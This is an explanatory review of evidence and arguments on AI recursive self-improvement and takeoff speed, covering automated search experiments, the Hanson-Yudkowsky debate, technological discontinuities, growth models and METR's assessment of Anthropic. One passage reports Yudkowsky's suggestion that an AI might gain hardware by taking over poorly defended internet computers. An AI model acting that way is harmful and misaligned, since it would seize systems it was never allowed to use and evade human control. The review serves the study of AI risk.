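The main experiment compared this system with an otherwise identical one whose policy never changed. One task was to write a fast solver for the lasso, a common statistical method. Both systems had five rounds, with at most 110 model calls per round with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 640 with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

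| Model and policy | Calls to the model | Average running time on six new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, fixed | 550 | 3,587 ms |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, improving | 317 | 2,931 ms |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, fixed | 3,200 | 2,517 ms |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, improving | 1,879 | 2,351 ms |

The improving policy used about 40% fewer calls with either model. It is less clear whether the solvers were better. With 3.1 Pro, the improving system's solver was slower on five of the six datasets, and its average was better only because of a large gain on the sixth. With 3.7 Flash, its solver was faster on five of the six.

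On two of four tasks that involved writing code for graphics processors, the improving policy matched the fixed one with 1.8 and 2.4 times fewer candidates. On the other two, it produced code that was 1.4 and 2.1 times as fast. It did slightly better on one of three mathematics problems, tied on another and did slightly worse on the last. Zheng and colleagues also used the system to improve a coding agent's harness, which raised its score on a benchmark of 89 tasks from 72.5% to 80.9%. They didn't compare this result with a fixed policy's because they estimated that running one would cost over $100,000. The search also chose harnesses by their scores on those same 89 tasks, so the final figure is probably a little too high.

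These results are good evidence that a search can learn to waste less effort. But the new datasets test only the solver that the search found, and no comparable test shows whether an exploration policy learned on one problem helps with a different one. Later rounds also didn't consistently gain more than earlier ones. On one of the graphics tasks, the policy cut the number of attempts per round from 110 to 50 while the search was progressing well. Progress then levelled off, and resumed as the policy increased its effort again. The agent that rewrites the policy stays the same throughout, so even a steadily improving policy wouldn't make the system better at improving policies.

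### Revising the search while it runs

*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, Huawei, 2026) lets a single agent change almost everything about its own search, including the procedure it uses to revise itself. After each batch of candidates, the agent can look at the results and rewrite its rules for choosing parents, its instructions to the agents that write the candidates, its memory or its diagnostic tools. The researchers tested Organon on 21 tasks, with at most 100 candidates for each, and compared it with three other search systems that used the same main language model and the same limit on candidates.

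Organon had the best score on all ten programming contest problems, and its average was 20.5% higher than that of the strongest competitor. It also won on three of four graphics tasks and came first on one of three mathematical problems. On four problems in computer systems, it led on three, two of them by a tiny margin, and tied on the other. The contest scores come from test cases that the search didn't use. But the limit counts only candidates, not the work of analysing results and rewriting the search, so Organon may have used more computation than its competitors.

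Some of the revisions corrected the agent's own mistakes. In one run, a faulty rule kept the five worst candidates instead of the five best. After the agent noticed and fixed it, the search recovered a discarded candidate from which the eventual winner descended. On 12 of the tasks, the agent withdrew at least one of its earlier changes.

On 14 of the 21 tasks, at least 70% of the total improvement came after the first revision. But the agent always made its first revision within eight attempts, so at least 92 attempts in a run of 100 came afterwards. A search that never revised itself would also make most of its progress in that time. A better test would compare Organon with a version that can't revise itself. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine the effect of any particular revision from single runs, and they leave such comparisons to future work.

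They also don't report whether later revisions helped more than earlier ones. The timing of improvements varied a lot between tasks. In packing circles into a square, 99% of the improvement came before the first revision, and the search later made almost no progress over 17 attempts. Each task starts again from the original agent, so nothing Organon learns about searching on one task carries over to the next.

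### What a test of compounding would need

A direct test would have several successive versions of a searcher each improve the same starting agent with the same budget. Researchers would measure how much computation each version needed to reach a given gain on tasks that none of the versions had used. The language model has to stay fixed, or the results won't separate the effect of better searching from that of a better model.

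| Requirement | AIDE² | Dream-RSI | Organon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal budgets | Yes | Same limit on calls to the model | Same limit on candidates, but perhaps more computation |
| New tasks for the improved searcher | Yes, four benchmarks | No | No |
| Several rounds | Seven accepted rewrites | 5 to 10 rounds | Median of 11 revisions per task |
| Improved version improves itself faster | Inconclusive | No test | No test |

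AIDE² meets the first three requirements and is the only one of these experiments that attempted the last. Hyperagents provides evidence that a search can produce a better improver, but it does not show whether the gains grow or shrink from one generation of improvers to the next.

Noise is a large part of the difficulty. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference half as large as the noise between runs takes about 63 runs of each version. AIDE² took eight days to complete 100 steps. At that pace, 63 runs of 50 steps for each of two versions would take about 500 days if done one after another. A company with a lot of computing power could do these runs in parallel, so the best evidence may first appear inside a company with no obligation to publish it.

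Genewein and colleagues suggest looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws", which would predict how such a process develops. These laws would have to fit data comparing successive versions. Newer benchmarks provide some of the missing evidence. *RSIBench-Infra* (2026), for example, measures how well agents speed up the systems that train and run AI models, using fixed workloads and independent checks. It also describes RSI-Exam, which reruns an agent's improvements in isolation on hidden problems. Both can establish that an improvement is real, which is necessary but not sufficient to show that improvements compound.

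### What the two surveys conclude

Two surveys from 2026 reach similar conclusions using different methods. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, Hao Wu, Fan Xu and colleagues (2026) compare studies by whether they use independent tests, control resources, check for transfer to other tasks and run for several rounds. They find that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. They conclude that existing studies don't yet establish "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". The survey is from late September and hasn't been peer-reviewed. Organon appeared shortly afterwards but doesn't test for acceleration, and AIDE²'s ignition test was inconclusive, so neither gives a reason to change the conclusion.

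Chen and colleagues, in their July survey, put more weight on the source of the feedback. Systems that train only on their own output tend to degrade, and nobody has established how much outside information is enough to prevent this. AIDE², Dream-RSI and Organon avoid the problem because running a program on real data supplies new information at every step. Relying on these runs also limits them to tasks that a program can score.

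Chen and colleagues suggest that mature self-improving systems may look more like a growing collection of tested methods, attached to a model that improves much more slowly, than like a rapidly rising intelligence. The 2026 experiments fit this description well, but partly because their design allowed no other result. All three improve the code around a language model and leave the model unchanged.

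A system that also retrains its model could go further. Chen and colleagues describe one, A-Evolve-Training, that ran the whole post-training process for a 30-billion-weight model without human involvement, for four rounds over several weeks. It came eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. Partway through, the system detected that its internal score was rising while its results on the outside test were not, and it changed its search to stop relying on that score. This is impressive automated research, but people set the objective and the search space. The result would be evidence of compounding only if the newly trained model took over the research and did the next round better than its predecessor.

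## Could a single discovery cause a sudden jump in capability?

A single discovery could cause a sudden jump if it let existing computers do far more than they do now. The largest advances in machine learning so far were each worth between one and 17 years of ordinary progress, depending on the advance and on how fast ordinary progress is. Some writers expect a much bigger one, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

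1. General intelligence has a compact core, a fairly short algorithm that can learn almost anything.
2. People or an automated search could find it.
3. By then there will be much more hardware in place than the algorithm needs. This surplus is an overhang.
4. Capability will therefore leap as soon as someone runs the algorithm on that hardware.

The argument doesn't need a search that gets better at searching, so the lack of evidence for compounding isn't an objection to it.

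### From the 2008 debate to *Foom & Doom*

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could improve very quickly. Yudkowsky argued that a single insight can produce many gains at once, because an insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole class of problems easier. He also emphasized feedback, meaning how quickly a system's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He suggested that an AI might get more hardware by taking over the poorly defended computers on the internet.

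Yudkowsky's 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* examines how much more intelligent a mind can become by using its intelligence to improve its own thinking. He took human evolution as evidence that the returns don't diminish sharply. He also thought human brains and institutions were so inefficient that AI would be far better than humans at AI research.

Nick Bostrom expressed the speed of a takeoff as a ratio in *Superintelligence*:

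rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A hardware overhang lowers recalcitrance because existing hardware is easy to add. Bostrom also describes a content overhang, such as a library that a new AI could read as soon as it was able to. In his most extreme case, researchers lack one key insight for a long time while everything else is ready. When they find it, the AI might go from below human level to far above it without stopping in between.

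Steven Byrnes's argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) depends the most on intelligence having a compact core. He thinks that language models will never reach superintelligence, but that a more brain-like learning algorithm will, with surprisingly little computation. His evidence for the core is the human cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. The instructions for building it fit in a small genome, and people with the same brain design invented farming, science and rockets.

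Byrnes guesses that a human-level AI of this kind would need about one gaming graphics card, even for training. He thinks that once the new approach was clearly relevant to general AI, superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. He contrasts this with the AI 2027 forecast, in which the same progress takes millions of person-years.

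The estimate is so low because Byrnes thinks an algorithm that learns from scratch will already have overcome the main obstacles by the time it matches people. Language models, in his view, acquire many human skills quickly by imitating text, and then it becomes unclear how to go beyond what people know. He compares an algorithm that learns from scratch to AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A closely related program, AlphaGo Zero, went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human Go player to beyond the best in about 25 hours of a single training run. However, Go programs as a whole took many years to cross the range of human ability, and AlphaGo Zero built on that research.

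### Could a search find the core?

One objection to the idea of a compact core is that someone would probably have found it already. Byrnes replies that short answers can be very hard to find. For example, nobody has claimed the $1 million prize for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, although the proof may turn out to be elegant. This is a fair reply, but it also means that the core's compactness is no reason to expect a search to find it soon.

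Byrnes expects the new approach to look unimpressive until shortly before it succeeds, because language models will outperform it at nearly everything. If he is right, an automated search that kept only the highest scorers on current benchmarks would discard it. The approach might therefore be more likely to come from researchers who pursue an idea for theoretical reasons, or from a search that deliberately preserves unusual candidates.

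The usual objection to a sudden jump is that a worse version would come first. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a general AI is easier to build than the full version, so someone will build it earlier, and it will already have large effects. Much of the later debate responds to this essay.

Evolution provides some support for this objection. It worked by small changes, most of which had to be useful when they appeared, so the brain's algorithm probably contains parts that help without the rest. If it has 20 such parts, researchers who have found eight might have a useful but limited AI and need years to find the others. But researchers may find the parts in a different order than evolution did, and the parts they have might do little until they find the last one, just as a steam engine copied piece by piece may not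 run until it is complete.

### How large the overhang could be

If a human-level AI needed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a common estimate for the brain, the largest known AI data centre could run 1.5 million copies at human speed. The lowest published estimate for the brain would allow 1.5 billion copies, and the highest would allow none.

The common estimate is that the brain does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person's brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 30, a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. A company that discovered an algorithm as efficient as the brain's could immediately train a system much larger than a brain, or repeat a brain-sized training run many times.

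One respondent to Byrnes suggested that the first working version might need 1,000 times as much computation as the brain. Training it would then take 10²⁷ FLOP, twice as much as Grok 4's training run, and the largest data centre could run only 1,500 copies. Reaching the brain's efficiency would take about six more years if efficiency tripled every year, though AI systems that were already useful might speed this up.

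Byrnes expects developers to make the easy efficiency gains early, while the approach still looks irrelevant. He also thinks that once researchers understood the brain's method in outline, about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers would help them fill in the details. This is possible, but nobody can check how efficient the first version would be until someone has the algorithm. The third premise is therefore much less secure than the amount of hardware makes it seem.

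### From apes to humans

The main evidence that a small change can produce a large jump in capability comes from human evolution. Nervous systems evolved for hundreds of millions of years without producing a technological species. Then, in the six million years after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, the human brain grew to about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, apparently without any radically new parts, and humans came to dominate the planet.

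Yudkowsky stresses that natural selection never favoured engineering ability directly. Brains that evolved to make hand axes and outwit rivals can also design nuclear power stations. He infers that a small addition to some designs makes a mind far more general. If evolution could reach such a design, AI researchers might too.

Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for technological power. A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on inventing tools or passing on knowledge, so simple changes that would have greatly improved those abilities could go unused for a long time. When circumstances changed and selection began to favour these abilities, they improved quickly. In the same way, a breeder who had selected horses only for strength might make rapid progress after switching to speed. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching others, even when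 the group gains a lot.

AI developers, by contrast, always want useful systems, so Christiano expects usefulness to improve fairly steadily, without many easy gains being neglected. Even in his version of a slow takeoff, growth is dramatic. The world economy doubles over four years, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year.

Yudkowsky replies that Christiano has explained why evolution took so long to reach designs where small changes produce large gains in capability, but that such designs still exist. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. He sees no reason to assume that AI will avoid similar thresholds just because its developers have different aims.

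*Continuing the takeoffs debate* argues that culture could have become valuable abruptly even under steady selection. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill passes through an average of 1/(1 − p) people, counting the one who fails to copy it. This is 10 people when p is 90%, 20 at 95%, and 100 at 99%. Small improvements in memory or attention could therefore greatly increase how much knowledge a group accumulates.

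The essay gives rough probabilities for the main reason that other animals lack advanced culture: 40% that culture is of little use without better general and social abilities, 45% that selection did not favour it directly, and 15% that it is too complex for them to acquire. Only the second explanation fits Christiano's argument well.

Developers can also overlook promising approaches. Many AI researchers lost interest in neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* described the limits of simple ones. The essay assigns a 50% probability to the claim that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture, and only 30% to the claim that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement to AI. Even so, its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

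Christiano's reply seems stronger for the AI industry than for a single algorithm search. A company tests its models on many kinds of work, and its customers soon notice what is missing, whereas a search selects only for its fitness signal. If that signal is how well a small model predicts text, a change that hardly affects prediction but greatly improves long-term planning could go unnoticed until someone trained a large model with it. This would be the same kind of surprise as human technology, though wider testing would probably reveal the improvement before the change had spread far.

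### Whether culture did most of the work

Quintin Pope gives a different explanation of the human leap in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden burst in AI capabilities.) An animal passes on its genes, but most of what it learns disappears when it dies. Pope conservatively assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. If culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of what people learn, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times as fast as evolution could add it.

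On this account, brains improved gradually, and progress became sudden because culture stopped nearly all of what they learned from being lost. Pope argues that AI development has no comparable waste. Developers use most of their computation to train one large model, rather than training millions of small ones and deleting them. They start each new model from scratch, but each uses far more computation than the last. If each model uses five times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used only a quarter as much as the newest, so reusing that work perfectly would add little.

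Algorithm search resembles the arrangement Pope calls wasteful, because it trains many candidates and discards what most of them learned. But the wasted compute is small by the standards of present AI. A million training runs of 10²¹ FLOP each total 10²⁷ FLOP, only twice the compute used to train Grok 4. If candidates could inherit everything their predecessors learned, they would be far more capable than other small models, but not necessarily far more capable than the largest existing ones.

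Byrnes's main answer to this kind of argument is that people created culture without outside help. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can invent one together, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with Nicaraguan Sign Language. A language model trained on no grammatical text would not do the same. Chimpanzees also live in groups and can watch one another, yet they have built up very little shared knowledge. Some change in the brain must have made the difference, but Pope's account doesn't establish that the change was large.

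Pope's argument is therefore good evidence against expecting a 100,000-fold speed-up in AI by analogy with human history, but weaker evidence that AI isn't missing any important ability. For example, most language models keep their weights fixed while people use them, so millions of copies do similar work without learning directly from one another. A method that let them combine their experience could produce a noticeable jump, although developers already get part of this benefit by training new models on records of older models' work.

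Pope thinks a fast takeoff is possible by other means. AI systems might contribute to AI research, or deliberately gather new data that makes them more capable. He expects either to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture.

### Many parts and much content

Hanson doubts the first premise, that there is a compact core to find. In the 2008 debate he imagined a company called UberTool, which plans to privately develop a set of tools that improve one another until it can dominate most industries. He asked why a small team of self-improving AI minds should be any more plausible.

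Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had correctly foreseen much of the future, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concludes that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also require "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

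He takes a similar view of minds. He thinks a system's power comes mostly from how much it knows, and less from the design that organises this knowledge. For this reason he liked Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. If he is right, no single algorithm will bring a leap, because a new system would still have to acquire all that knowledge.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak because better tools helped the team but didn't change the brains that designed the tools. An AI that improved its own thinking would affect its next improvement much more directly.

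Language models provide some evidence for each side. They need an enormous amount of content, as Hanson expected, but a fairly simple algorithm learns it from text, and almost none of it is entered by hand as in Cyc. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) discusses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000. Byrnes roughly divides this 600-fold saving into 8-fold from better data, 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from more efficient code. These are guesses, and Byrnes says he isn't an expert on the subject, but if they are about right, better content mattered more than better algorithms.

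### How often technologies jump

Large jumps are rare in the history of technology, but they do happen. The research group AI Impacts looked for them in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* by comparing each advance with the previous trend. If a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and one event raised it by 50, that event was worth 25 years of progress. The investigation calls a jump moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years and large if it is worth more.

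The project examined 38 trends and found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of them. It attributes the jumps to 63 events, but many of these depend on how one draws the earlier trend. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and clear. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, adds five clear jumps of between 10 and 100 years. The best-known large jump came from the first nuclear weapons, which released energy by a new physical process and made explosives far more powerful for their weight almost at once.

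These numbers overstate how common jumps are, since AI Impacts mostly looked at technologies that someone already suspected had jumped. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to correct for this with a list of 50 technologies. It judges that 12 had a big discontinuity and guesses that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That makes four in 50, or 8%, which the paper says may be too high.

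A rate of 8% per technology is low, but not low enough to dismiss the possibility, and it doesn't translate directly into a chance of sudden superintelligence. A jump worth 100 years of progress can be modest in a slow-moving field. If a measure improves by 0.1% a year, such a jump raises it by only about 10%. The leap Byrnes expects would have to be large in absolute terms, in a field that already progresses quickly.

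### The largest advances in machine learning

The table applies the same method to the three best-known algorithmic advances in language models. It measures each gain by how many times more training computation the older method would need to do equally well. The last two columns convert this into years of progress at two rates: algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, and the 30% a year that Byrnes estimates for core learning algorithms since 2018.

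| Advance | Gain | Years at threefold a year | Years at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer instead of LSTM, at 2017 scale | 77-fold | 4 | 17 |
| Corrected rule for dividing computation between model size and data, at 2023 scale | 3.7-fold | 1 | 5 |
| Early reasoning training | About 10-fold | 2 | 9 |

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the first two gains from small models and published scaling rules. The last comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. Reasoning training teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI estimated how much more initial training OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, an early reasoning model, on difficult science and mathematics questions. The gain could be very different on other tasks.

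Of the three advances, only the transformer passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, and only at the slower rate. Byrnes expects the next approach to need a thousandth of the training computation that language models needed in 2022, and to do things they can't. That reduction in computation alone is 13 times the transformer's gain at 2017 scale. Three advances are too few to rule out a rarer and larger one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also treats the fact that past gains depended on scale as weak evidence that they are a poor guide to future gains.

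The transformer's gain was also less sudden than its size suggests. Its advantage grew with the computation available, so developers got part of it in 2017 and more as they used more computation. If nobody had tried a transformer until 2023, switching would have produced a gain of about 350-fold at once, according to Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation. This is a modest but realistic example of an overhang. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* argues more generally that when more hardware makes an insight more valuable, finding it later produces a bigger jump.

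Byrnes instead concludes from the same history that, if the transformer and a further tenfold gain account for most of the progress in core learning algorithms, researchers must get close to the limits of a new approach fairly quickly. He considers this weak evidence for his view that little research would separate the first impressive brain-like AI from superintelligence. But language models took years of larger training runs and better data to become as capable as they are. His conclusion depends on the disputed assumption that brain-like AI would need little of either.

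### What a search log would contain

An algorithm search can record every candidate and its scores, which might give some warning of a jump. If each part of the core helps on its own, the scores will improve gradually, perhaps by larger amounts later as the parts begin to reinforce one another. If the core does nothing until every part is present, the scores will stay flat until the successful candidate appears. Researchers therefore couldn't tell from flat scores whether there is no core or the search is one step away from finding it.

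The strongest sign of a coming jump would be a single change that improved many unrelated skills, including ones the fitness signal didn't cover, and whose advantage grew with each larger test. If Byrnes's theory is right, another sign would be a candidate that scores badly after a short run but learns unusually fast from little data. A search that records only final scores would miss such a candidate.

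Some apparent jumps come from the way a test is scored. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a candidate must get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the task 12% of the time. At 95% per step the figure is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. The completion rate rises sharply even though performance on individual steps improves gradually. The rise could still matter a great deal to users, but researchers who tracked individual steps could have seen it coming.

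If progress is going to stay gradual, the gains should be spread over many changes, undoing any one change should reduce performance only slightly, and each further gain should usually require testing more candidates than the last. The public logs, including that of AIDE², mostly fit this pattern.

A long run of small gains provides only limited reassurance that a jump won't follow. If a search has accepted 1,000 improvements and none was a jump, one can conclude with 95% confidence that jumps make up less than about 0.3% of improvements, assuming each improvement had the same independent chance of being a jump. But at a rate of 0.3%, the next 1,000 improvements would have about a 95% chance of including at least one jump.

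## Would the gains compound fast enough for a fast takeoff?

Even without one large discovery, progress could accelerate if each improvement in software produced enough extra research to find the next one sooner. Whether that would cause a fast takeoff depends mainly on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much progress AI researchers can make without more chips for their experiments. The best outside measurement so far shows Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as in earlier years, but it doesn't show whether the pace would keep rising on its own.

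### A model of compounding research

Let A be the level of software, so that A doubles when the same chips can do twice as much AI work of the same quality. Let R be research input, meaning the work that goes into improving software. A standard model from the economics of growth is

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β).

The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. If λ is 0.6, twice as much research makes software improve 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each time software doubles, the same amount of research makes it grow only 71% as fast as before.

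While people do the research, R depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, R rises with A, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Setting R equal to A makes the growth rate A^(λ−β), so growth accelerates if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, exceed 1.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, which makes r 1.2. Each doubling of software then speeds up growth by a factor of 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time. If the first takes one unit of time, the total is 1 + 0.933 + 0.933² + …, which adds up to about 15, so an unlimited number of doublings would fit into about 15 times the length of the first. Genewein and colleagues note that in real systems, frictions usually bend such curves into an S shape long before they reach infinity, but nobody knows when that would happen in AI research.

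If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8 and progress slows gradually, with each doubling taking about 7% longer than the last. Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, take 14 times as long as the first doubling, compared with 7.5 times when r is 1.2.

How long this takes depends on the length of the first doubling. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which is a doubling every 7.6 months. The table keeps β at 0.5 and shows how long ten doublings take, first if AI takes over research at that pace, and then if research becomes ten times as fast the moment AI takes over.

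| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings at the present pace | Ten doublings after a tenfold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 23% longer | 19 years | 23 months |
| 0.8 | 7% longer | 8.8 years | 10.5 months |
| 1.2 | 7% shorter | 4.7 years | 5.7 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 2.1 years | 2.5 months |

The initial jump can matter more than whether r is above 1. With a tenfold jump and an r of 0.8, software improves a thousandfold in less than a year, even though each doubling takes longer than the one before. With an r of 1.2 and no jump, the same improvement takes nearly five years. A large jump is possible because a company could run far more AI researchers than it has human ones, and they could work faster. Nobody knows how many doublings separate human-level AI from superintelligence, so the table can't show when either scenario would reach superintelligence.

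### Estimates of r

If software efficiency and research input both grow steadily, r is the logarithm of efficiency's yearly growth factor divided by the logarithm of research input's. For example, if algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research input grows 2.5-fold, r is log 3 ÷ log 2.5, or about 1.2. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows sixfold a year, which would make r about 2 with the same growth in research input.

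Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reviewed evidence of this kind from several areas of software. They concluded that r could well be above 1, in which case fully automated research could accelerate without more chips. In a companion paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated about a 60% chance that full automation would fit more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years into one.

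A range that wide includes both a loop that soon fades and one that finishes within months, so these probabilities rest heavily on judgement. The data are poor because companies don't publish how much research effort went into each improvement. A more basic problem is that researchers' computing power kept growing throughout the period. If some of the progress came from the extra experiments this allowed, the historical r is too high for a future in which AI labour grows but computing power doesn't.

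### When experiments hold research back

A thousand AI researchers with one computer between them would spend most of their time waiting for results. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour L and experiments K have equal weight, research input is

R = (½L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½K^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to R = 2LK/(L + K). If L and K both start at 1, R is also 1. Ten times as much labour raises R to 20/11, or about 1.8, but the compute bottleneck prevents any amount of labour from raising it above 2. If λ is 0.6, doubling R makes software improve only 1.5 times as fast. Once R stops rising, each doubling of software takes 41% longer than the last if β is 0.5.

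| Elasticity of substitution | R with 10 times the labour | R with 100 times the labour | R with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | Unlimited |

An elasticity of 1 sets no ceiling, but it weakens the loop considerably. R is then √L × √K. If only L grows, its exponent in the growth model falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and an r of 1.2 falls to 0.6. For growth to accelerate with a fixed stock of chips, the r measured when both inputs were growing would have to be above 2.

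In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. When they counted all research compute equally, they got 2.58, which would make labour a good substitute for compute and so favour a fast takeoff. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the leading models a company could run, the estimate was close to zero, which would mean that a shortage of compute could prevent one. The data are too limited to tell which estimate is right, because they cover only four companies, whose staff and compute mostly grew together.

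Much of the disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. Supporters of a software-only explosion answer the bottleneck argument by saying that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability, so K rises along with A and r goes back up to 1.2. AI researchers could also choose more informative experiments and stop bad ones early. This reply fails if researchers have to test important ideas on models as large as the latest ones, which keep growing.

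Under the extreme model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a self-improvement loop on fixed hardware would eventually stop, because better algorithms would need more computation for training than was available. The loop might continue if researchers found algorithms that didn't need scale. METR's *Notes* describe the underlying research, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues (2026), as a model of whether the feedback from AI research could be strong enough to sustain itself.

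### Arguments that growth would slow

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that research tends to become less productive as the easy ideas run out. One of his examples is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. By the 2010s, sustaining that doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Diminishing returns slow growth, but they don't rule out acceleration, because the growth model already includes them as β. Moore's law is an example of high returns. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times in the same period, which suggests an r of nearly 5. That estimate is probably too high, since the industry also benefited from expensive new factories and progress in other fields, but the example still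 isn't evidence that r is below 1.

Thorstad's stronger argument is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computation for steady gains in playing strength. Genewein and colleagues likewise say that AI progress would be slow if each equal step in ability required multiplying computing power by a constant factor. In the growth model, though, A can rise without any AI becoming more intelligent, because more efficient software allows more copies to run. A company with a million copies of a good researcher might make progress very quickly. But the copies might mostly repeat each other's work, in which case λ would be low and progress would be slow, as Thorstad argues.

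The technologist Ramez Naam (2014) made a similar argument in *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, saying that the difficulty of designing a mind probably rises faster than its intelligence. If designing a mind twice as intelligent takes four times as much work, and that mind works twice as fast, then each doubling of intelligence takes twice as long as the last. In the growth model, this corresponds to a λ of 1 and a β of 2, so r is 0.5. Naam's reasoning is correct if difficulty rises this fast, but he supports that assumption mainly by analogy with hard problems in other fields, and estimates of r from software are generally higher.

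He also points out that companies such as Intel are already far more capable than any individual, and that they use their own chips to design better ones without causing an intelligence explosion. This is useful evidence about partial automation. If people still do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, even infinitely fast machines can make the whole job only ten times as fast. Intel's chips never replaced its engineers, so its history doesn't show what would happen if AI replaced all researchers.

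### METR's study of Anthropic

The estimate of a twofold rate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about 15 employees and saw test scores for unreleased models, as well as data on training, staffing and AI use.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the score had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement, which applies only to well-specified tasks, is that progress in October 2026 was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

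The estimate depends partly on the method of analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

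80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, which usually brings a one-off gain. Allowing for that, he says, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores aren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part of its reasoning that Anthropic allowed it to publish. This is a fair reply, but outsiders can't judge how good the unpublished reasons are.

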